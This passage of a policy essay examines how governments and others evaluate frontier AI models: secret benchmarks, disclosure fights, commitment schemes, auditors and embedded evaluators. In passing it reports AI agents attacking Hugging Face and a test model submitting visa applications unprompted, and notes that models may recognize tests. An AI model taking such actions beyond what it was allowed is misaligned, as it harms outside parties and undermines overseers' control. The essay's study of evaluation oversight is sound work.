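The comparison with drugs has limits, because the criteria for a clinical trial can't help anyone attack a power station, while the government's test tasks might. The government's argument for hiding those tasks is therefore sound, but it doesn't extend to the program's rules, the names of the models tested or the results. An adversary who learns that a model crossed the threshold in September still doesn't know which attacks the testers tried. Hickok's point about consistency is the most important one for partisan capture, because outsiders can't check for equal treatment without a list of models and outcomes.

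People with different politics share this worry. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the government's role in choosing early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

### How officials have carried out the order

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, an unnamed White House official acknowledged that it was not classified, but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). White House staff then briefed selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies knew nothing of the contents. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that they might have to decide whether to join without seeing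 the terms, which favors established companies over new ones.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in late August that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The public therefore learned of that review from OpenAI itself, and did not learn the result. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or even say who took part. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the program a de facto licensing system and asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to UK AISI, which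 depends on access to companies' models.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records in August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark. In its complaint, it contrasts the government's silence with what happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report and two outside groups had published their own analysis.

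The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director found 30 records totaling 60 pages and released none of them. The records are the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages that name trusted partners. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal and says it came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

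The office relied partly on an exemption for national security secrets, although an official had described the framework as unclassified in August. The two positions may be consistent, because officials can classify a record after someone requests it if they follow a special procedure. But the office also claimed that it could not separate out any releasable passage. Seven months earlier, in its proposed rules on such requests, it had affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure" (Office of the National Cyber Director's *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026)). Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

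The four-group procedure would settle most of this dispute. The steps of the review, the rights of participants and the legal authority would be published at once, because none of them helps an attacker. Any passage that reveals the threshold or the test tasks would go to cleared reviewers. The partners' names are harder to classify. The government says it derived them from confidential customer lists, and thieves could also use a published list to locate a powerful model before its release. The names could be withheld until the model is on general sale, but the number of partners and the criteria for choosing them would have to be published at once.

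### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve has argued over secret tests for much longer than any AI institution has. Each year it estimates how much large banks would lose in an invented recession with high unemployment and falling property prices. Since 2020, the results have helped determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. A harsh result is therefore expensive for a bank, as a harsh finding would be for an AI company.

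For years the Fed published the recession scenario and each bank's results by name, but withheld the full models it used to turn the scenario into losses. In 2019 it explained that banks that knew the models could move into loans whose risk the models underestimated, which would improve their results without reducing their real risk. Many banks might choose the same loans and get into trouble together. They might also neglect their own risk models and copy the Fed's. As a compromise, the Fed described its models in more detail and published the losses they predicted for invented groups of loans.

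This did not satisfy the banks. On 24 December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio groups sued the Fed in Ohio. They wanted to keep the stress tests but argued that models that set capital requirements are in effect rules, and federal law generally requires agencies to publish rules in draft and consider public comments. The banks also complained that their requirements changed sharply from year to year for reasons they could not see. The Fed had announced plans to make the tests more transparent the day before the suit.

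In October 2025 the Fed's board proposed to publish the models in full and to invite public comment on each year's scenario and on every important change to the models. It expected outside experts to improve the models and said the public should be able to hold it to account. Governor Michael Barr, who had led the Fed's bank supervision until that February, voted against the proposal. He feared that banks would adjust to the published models and that the Fed would become slow to update them.

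An older case partly supports Barr. From 2002 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, used a stress test that it had published in full as a regulation. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in 2015 that the regulator had not updated the test's central mortgage model as lending changed. The companies kept meeting the test's requirement until shortly before the government took control of them in 2008.

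The banks got most of what they wanted before a judge ruled on their claim. In February 2026 the board adopted that year's scenario after public comment. It also froze test-based capital requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models.

Supporters of a secret AI benchmark can cite the Fed's reasons for secrecy, but the Fed's practice doesn't support withholding results. Even when it guarded its models most closely, the Fed told the public which banks it had tested and how each had done, as the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires. The banks' success is a poor argument for publishing AI test questions. Fed examiners can inspect a bank's loans and see how it has adjusted to a published model, whereas a developer that trains on test questions leaves much less evidence. Some AI test questions could also help someone attack a hospital, a risk that models of loan losses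 don't carry. The banks' legal argument applies better to AI, because people should be able to comment on a threshold that decides whether a company may sell a product before officials apply it.

### Proving that a secret test is sound

An institution can keep a test secret and still give outsiders reasons to trust it, most simply by publishing some sample questions. In late 2026 the data company Scale AI released results from DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it developed with the US center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives the subjects, the number of questions and the scores of roughly 30 models, which averaged about 50 percent, but the test data remains private. Complete sample questions would help readers judge how hard the test is. Somebody outside the institution should draw them at random, because testers would choose their best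 ones.

Test questions withheld from the public can still reach the AI industry. Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought almost half of the company in 2025. Nobody has reported a leak of DualChem, but a government test is safer with an organization that doesn't sell to AI developers.

Publishing retired questions allows a fuller check. If the institution replaces half of its questions each year, oldest first, every question becomes public after two years, along with the models' answers and the scores. That is too late to affect the sale of the model, but testers have a reason to score honestly if they know that others will eventually check their work. Replacing the questions takes considerable work, since a 600-question test would need 300 new ones a year.

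Outsiders also need to know that the questions published later are the ones the testers used. A cryptographic commitment proves this. Before the test, the institution puts the questions, scoring rules and threshold into a file *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and puts both through a public formula called a hash function, *H*. It then publishes the result:

*C* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

With SHA-256, a common hash function, *C* is a fingerprint of 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. Two years later the institution publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with *C*.

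The random number keeps outsiders from guessing the contents. If the file contained only the words "crossed" or "did not cross", someone could fingerprint both and see which matched. To cheat, the institution would have to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint. With the best known general method, that would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or 3 followed by 38 zeros.

The institution can also retire questions one at a time. It fingerprints each question together with a different random number, then fingerprints the results in pairs, repeating this until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. With 512 questions, this takes nine rounds. To prove that a retired question belonged to the original set, the institution has to reveal only the question, its random number and nine other fingerprints.

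A commitment cannot show that the questions were fair or that the testers used them. A dishonest institution could also commit to three different thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one. A public register with one numbered commitment per test would prevent this.

Someone independent therefore has to examine the secret method. Since 2012, a council of outside academics has advised the Fed on checking its models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes having federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, examine the NSA's benchmark. These centers have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Using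 them also answers Gottheimer's objection that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and clearances for government reviews.

However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for the centers that the Federation names, so they would be independent of the developers but not of the government. Adding a few academics with security clearances, whom neither the NSA nor the White House chooses, would help. The reviewers should publish a signed certificate stating what they examined, what they found wrong and whether anyone refused them access. If they decline to certify the test, the public should learn that too.

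If 30 of 600 questions are flawed and the reviewers check 60 at random, they have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one flawed question. If someone has doctored only three, the chance of finding one is about 27 percent. A random sample is therefore good for finding general carelessness but poor for finding deliberate manipulation, so the reviewers should also check every question that could have changed the outcome.

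### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI publishes much more than the American framework requires, although no law obliges it to. In early 2024 it said it would release selected results but keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. That May it reported on five models under color names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could not tell which companies had made them. By the end of the year it had published reports with its American counterpart on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its 2026 report on Mythos Preview included scores but left out any usable attack. It also releases Inspect, its evaluation software, for free.

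| | UK AISI | The US center | The framework under Order 14409 | The Fed's stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of those tested | Often, though some reports combine results | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison | No, unless a company speaks up | Every bank |
| Results | In its reports | In its reports | No | Every bank's losses and capital |
| Method | General description and free software | General description | Classified | Detailed description, with full models proposed in 2025 |
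| Test material | Mostly withheld | Partly public | Classified | The scenario, each year |
| Legal duty to publish results | None | None | None | Yes |

The British practice comes close to the four-group procedure in the reports that UK AISI publishes, but the institute publishes no complete list of its tests. If a company is missing from the reports, readers cannot tell whether the institute never tested its model, found nothing or withheld a warning. A public register with a line for every completed test would fix this at little cost. A minister could also end the practice without changing any law, and a statutory duty to keep the register would reduce that risk.

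### A rule against hiding embarrassment

The procedure needs a rule, which nobody can override, that the existence, direction and date of a finding are never kept secret merely because they embarrass someone. The direction is whether the model crossed the threshold, stayed below it or produced an inconclusive result. People can't ask for a finding they don't know exists. If the direction is secret, officials can announce the reassuring results and describe the others only as "completed". The date shows whether officials already had a warning when they made a decision.

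An official who wants to withhold a finding because it is embarrassing will give some other reason, so the publication officer should ask whether the same secrecy would be necessary if the finding concerned a company the government disliked. A commercial reason can justify a short delay, because the existence of an unannounced model may be a trade secret, but that reason ends when the company announces the model.

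The rule is harder to apply when revealing that a finding exists is itself dangerous. Suppose testers discover that a model anyone can download can take control of a pump used in many waterworks. Nobody else seems to know, and there is no fix. If the institution announces that this model has crossed the cyber threshold, attackers will know which model to try, and its developer cannot recall the copies. The rule allows a delay here because the reason is the danger to the pumps. But if the president praised the model last week, that danger could also serve as an excuse for a politically motivated delay.

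A commitment also helps here. The institution can publish one fingerprint every Monday, using a random file in weeks when it has no secret finding, so that outsiders learn nothing from the fingerprint itself. Cleared reviewers see any finding the same day and must agree that revealing its existence would be dangerous. The secrecy lasts 30 days, and each renewal needs their agreement again. Officials could still delay an embarrassing finding, but once it is published, anyone can confirm that it existed on that Monday and that nobody has changed its conclusion since.

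If the waterworks would need years to replace the pumps, the institution should publish a less specific finding after 90 days, saying that a downloadable model crossed the threshold in a test on industrial equipment but not mentioning the pump. If the reviewers agree, it could also withhold the model's name for longer. The drawback is that a friendly developer would benefit from the anonymity as much as any other.

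When a model was obtained by spying, the institution may be unable to give even an end date for withholding its findings. If an intelligence agency stole a foreign military's unreleased model and asked the institution to test it, any announcement would reveal the theft. Since the 1970s, American courts have let agencies refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when answering would itself reveal a secret. The rule needs a similar exception, perhaps lasting decades, with only cleared reviewers knowing about the test. To prevent governments from using the exception to hide other findings, it should cover only models that the developer has neither released nor submitted for testing.

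## Answering to government and keeping other evaluators

An institution that can publish a warning without a minister's permission still spends public money, and it can be slow, careless or unfair. Elected officials need to be able to discover and correct such failures. They can review how the institution works without having to approve its findings, but a determined government may still break this arrangement. Other evaluators should therefore be able to test the same models.

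### Accountability without approval

The institution and the responsible minister could agree on a plan at the start of each year. The minister would decide which dangers matter most, and could put biological weapons ahead of fraud. The plan would list dangers rather than companies, and would reserve part of the testing budget, perhaps a fifth, for tests the institution starts itself. A minister who wanted to change the plan during the year would send a written direction, which the institution would publish. Readers could then see whether the direction came just after a model from a company friendly to the minister began to do badly in tests.

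Once the institution's head signs a finding, no outsider may change it. The finding goes to the minister and the responsible legislative committee, including its senior minority member, on the same day. A minister who sees a finding first can keep asking for clarifications until the wording changes, but if opponents already have the same text, the minister can only reply to it. Security agencies still have the five working days before publication to object to particular details.

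Under parallel reporting, legislators may leak a finding or use it to attack the government before anyone has prepared a response. The practice is also constitutionally disputed in the United States. The Justice Department argued in 1982 that Congress may not make an executive agency report to it directly, without review by the agency's superiors. Congress has passed such laws anyway, but the objection is another reason to consider a body that answers to the legislature.

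Secret details can go into a classified annex for legislators with clearances. The annex must never contain the only statement of whether a model crossed the threshold, because legislators who read it there could not tell voters. Britain had a similar problem in 2019, when voters went into an election without seeing a finished report on Russian interference. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the report on 17 October to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, who had to clear it for publication. He did not clear it before the election on 12 December, and it was published only the following July. The government said that its checks were following the normal process, but the committee's chairman said he had heard no good reason for the delay. A fixed deadline for clearance would have avoided this dispute.

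The legislature's auditor can check whether the testers followed their published criteria, treated companies alike and spent their money properly. The auditor may repeat the scoring and report that a finding is unsound, but may not rewrite it.

Finally, the institution should keep a public log of contacts about pending findings. Similarly, people who lobby US Federal Communications Commission officials about most pending rules must generally file a summary of what they said within two business days. An AI institution's log would record who made contact, when, about which finding, what they asked for and whether the text changed. It would cover ministers, legislators and companies, and the institution would publish the entries with the finding. If staff reported informally to a White House office, as the US center's staff reportedly do, the log would show it.

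Someone could still apply improper pressure by calling a tester's personal phone. But the tester would have a duty to log the call, and an unlogged call, if discovered, would be evidence of misconduct. The log should leave out conversations about priorities and schedules, or officials and testers might stop talking to each other.

### Release dates and the Bureau of Labor Statistics

American statistical agencies have long had to publish numbers that can hurt a president. Since 1985, a White House budget office rule, Statistical Policy Directive No. 3, has required them to announce the release dates for major economic indicators before the year begins. The president receives the figures early, through the Council of Economic Advisers. The directive bars other executive branch officials from commenting publicly until an hour after the release. Directive No. 4, from 2008, requires agencies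 to describe other federal statistics neutrally too, and officials who want to add a political message must issue it separately.

A fixed release date makes interference visible, since everyone notices when a number is late, but early access is the weak point. On 1 June 2018, Trump, who had learned the job figures the night before, tweeted 69 minutes before their release that he was looking forward to seeing them. Traders took the message as a sign of good news. Britain's statistics office had ended ministers' early access to its figures in 2017.

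A finding about an AI company could move markets too. Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*. An AI institution cannot fully copy the British rule, because security agencies need time to check a report for dangerous details, but it can keep a list of everyone who sees the finding early and forbid them to comment or trade on it. It also cannot know a year ahead when a test will finish, but it could publish every Thursday at the same hour, so that each finding appears within five working days of being adopted.

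Release rules cannot stop a president from firing the head of a statistical agency over its numbers. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump ordered that the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, be fired. He said the numbers were "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad, but gave no evidence. He also accused her of inflating job figures before the 2024 election to help Kamala Harris. But in August 2024, before the election, the bureau had announced that its earlier count was probably about 818,000 jobs too high.

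Trump's defenders pointed to the size of the revisions, which was unusual outside a recession. Fewer employers were answering the bureau's surveys promptly, and Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the public needed a better explanation of the changes. Those were good reasons to audit the bureau's methods but not to dismiss the commissioner the same day. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the post in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless". He explained that the commissioner does not collect the data and sees the estimates only when they are finished.

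Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September, after some Republican senators showed little enthusiasm for it. The requirement for Senate approval therefore gave the bureau some protection that McEntarfer's four-year term did not provide, because the law lets a president remove the commissioner early.

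The release calendar worked on 1 August, because the weak jobs figures came out on time. But every later commissioner knows that McEntarfer was fired after they were published. Economists can at least compare the bureau's figures with tax records and private payroll data. If the head of an AI institution softened a finding on an unreleased model, outsiders would often have no other measurement to check it against.

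### A body that investigates and does not regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Congress set it up in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, and made it fully independent in 1975 because its investigations could require it to criticize the department. It has five members, no more than three from the same party. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them.

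Two of the legal rules that govern the board would suit an AI institution. The board must send its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the president, and no other agency may require it to submit the request for approval first. A president can still propose a smaller sum, but Congress knows what the board asked for. The secretary of transportation must also answer each recommendation from the board in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

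A written refusal does not prevent the next accident. In December 1996, after a fuel tank exploded on a Boeing 747 near New York and killed 230 people, the NTSB urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to keep flammable vapor out of aircraft tanks. The FAA did not issue its main rule until 2008. It had to consider the cost and wait for workable equipment, and separating assessment from decision allows a regulator to do that. But AI models change much faster than aircraft, so officials should answer a finding within days.

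The NTSB lets airlines, manufacturers and unions help collect evidence because they know the equipment, but it keeps them out of the analysis. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND study for the board, warned that companies facing lawsuits could still use this role to influence an investigation, and advised the board to use more outside experts. An AI institution that relies on a developer's engineers to explain a failure would have the same problem.

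The board has not escaped politics either. In May 2025 Trump dismissed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, before his term ended. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the members' protection from dismissal is doubtful, even though the board writes no rules for the industry. But it hears appeals from pilots who lose their licenses, and a court might treat that as executive power. A body that only did testing would avoid this problem by leaving such appeals to someone else.

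### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which now coordinates American AI policy, is much closer to the president. Trump announced it on 4 October 2026 in a social media post quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

Congress passed no law to create the force. Trump's executive order of 29 September only changes the government's vocabulary, and Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that it alters no statute and places no duties on companies. A president can have officials meet and advise him without a new law, but such a group has only the powers its members already hold, and he can dissolve it at any time. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the force lacked a durable strategy authorized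 by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The force's chair, intelligence director Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. Kupor used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks takes part from outside the government. The force must submit its report by 12 February 2027, 120 days after the adoption of its charter.

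The force has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess AI's risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Sacks also serves on the council, so he may have a part in both the risk assessment and the policy that follows from it.

Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require such warnings. The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

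The same task force plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement, with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission among its members, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Companies may be less candid if what they disclose could be used to prosecute them. American aviation separates safety reporting from enforcement. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the FAA, and the FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation that the pilot reported promptly.

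NDTV's account of the first meeting does not mention the US center, although it covers subjects that the center tests. The known connection was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director until November. He was reportedly going to help supervise the center's officials who moved to the White House, and Stan names him and Clayton as joint heads of the force's working group on the White House accord. His departure may have ended even that connection. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if companies are to set up their own internal and external evaluation. The Associated Press published his question in November, and nobody in the administration has answered it publicly.

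The force's leaders are named officials, voters can hold the president responsible for them, and a group that includes the vice president can settle quarrels between agencies. These advantages make it suitable for political direction, but it is a bad place to produce findings. On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the accord, and the White House announced afterwards that both sides "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may be correct, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not name the agency that made it, and the companies that made the discoveries helped deliver the reassurance.

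### Auditors whom the companies hire

The Force and the center both answer to one president, so a check on them has to come from elsewhere. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for one, at least on paper. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

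At the December meeting, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Each company therefore pays its auditor, grants the access and reviews its own compliance. The reports go to the board, and Crowell & Moring describes no duty to publish them. The signatories will also meet regularly to set standards for these controls, and they have a reason to choose standards that all of them can satisfy. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns.

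The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter notes that such promises can gradually shape what courts and the public consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that deceives customers about its safety practices. But the commission's chairman is a vice chair of the force, and the president can now dismiss him at will.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that changed these rules for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met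 the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several rules at once, the payment alone may not explain the result. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a model's behavior. Even so, the six companies could adopt the same rules by paying into a common fund and letting an outsider assign the auditors.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and has continuing access, instead of receiving a finished model shortly before release. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his 12 September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By 19 November OpenAI had an arrangement, though Zvi called its evaluators only "somewhat embedded".

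An embedded evaluator who watches the training can see early checkpoints, internal incidents and records of real use, which no short test can show. A model is also less likely to recognize ordinary work as a test. But the Associated Press points out that companies can limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them altogether.

Evaluators who share an office with a company may come to share its point of view. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, kept supervisors at the largest banks, and a 2009 review by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its staff had been too deferential to those banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at power plants, but it pays them itself and limits how long they stay at one site. AI companies could accept similar rotation. Their contracts with evaluators should also let an evaluator publish a warning after a short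 security check, and announce when a company reduced or ended access.

### Audits under state law

A state can make a voluntary audit a legal duty that neither the company nor the White House can simply cancel. Crowell & Moring singles out Illinois (SB 315) for requiring safety audits as well as the transparency plans and incident reports that have spread through state law.

California has concentrated on who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defense against some lawsuits. Such a defense gives developers as strong a reason to seek the easiest auditor as to seek an audit at all. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by auditors. In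 the fall of 2026, California enacted laws that Crowell & Moring describes as creating a process for validating AI auditors. A register can expose an auditor who certifies everything, but the developer may still choose and pay that auditor.

State audits are also exposed to party politics. Democrats govern both states, and a company close to Trump could suspect that a harsh report is partisan. State audits therefore need the same criteria, recusals and company replies that protect a federal institution. The federal government could also override the state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the draft Great American AI Act would set some of those laws aside.

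Congress could require audits and incident reports nationwide. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent third-party evaluation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win support from more than two-thirds of its members. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January 2027. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

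The table compares these evaluators. Where contracts or statutes differ, it gives the usual arrangement.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US center | Congress | The company, by agreement | The center, when officials let it |
| UK AISI | The British government | The company, by agreement | UK AISI, within the terms of its agreements |
| External auditor under the accord | The company | The company | The accord provides only for reports to the board |
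| Embedded evaluator | The company or the evaluator's donors | The company | The evaluator, if the contract allows it |
| Auditor under a state law | Usually the company | The company, under a legal duty | Depends on the statute |
| EU AI Office | The EU | The company, which the Commission can compel | The Commission |

### How much extra evaluators help

Suppose three evaluators independently examine a dangerous model, and each has a 60 percent chance of detecting and reporting the danger. The chance that none reports it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 94 percent, compared with 60 percent for a single evaluator.

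If all three evaluators depend on one grant of access, which they receive 70 percent of the time, the chance of a report falls to 0.7 × 0.936, or about 66 percent. Adding more evaluators cannot raise it above 70 percent.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| Three evaluators with certain access | 94% |
| Three evaluators, each with a separate 70% chance of access | 80% |
| Three evaluators with one shared 70% chance of access | 66% |
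| Six evaluators with one shared 70% chance of access | 70% |
| Three evaluators with one shared 90% chance of access | 84% |

With a shared grant, doubling the number of evaluators adds four percentage points, while raising the chance of access from 70 to 90 percent adds 19. Replacing the shared grant with separate ones adds 15. A company's right to block publication has the same effect as a shared grant if it covers every evaluator at once. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the British testers, which shows how one government can affect access that appears separate.

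The evaluators may also tend to miss the same dangers. Suppose each evaluator has a 0.9 probability of reporting the half of dangers that are easy to find, and a 0.3 probability of reporting the half that are hard. The average is still 0.6, but all three evaluators now miss a danger 17 percent of the time instead of 6.4 percent, and almost all the dangers they miss are hard ones. This overlap is likely when evaluators use the same tasks and software, or trained at the same company. Adding a fourth evaluator with a different method may help more than adding two who repeat the existing tests.

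More evaluators also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a danger in 5 percent of harmless models, three together will wrongly report one in about 14 percent. Officials should treat a warning from one evaluator as a reason to run a second test quickly, and evaluators that found no danger should publish that result too.

The best way to avoid a single point of failure is to give evaluators access on different grounds. One could rely on a state statute, another on a contract with the company, and a third on the European Commission's power to demand access. Evaluators need no permission to test models that anyone can download, so a university with enough computing power can check a government's findings about them.
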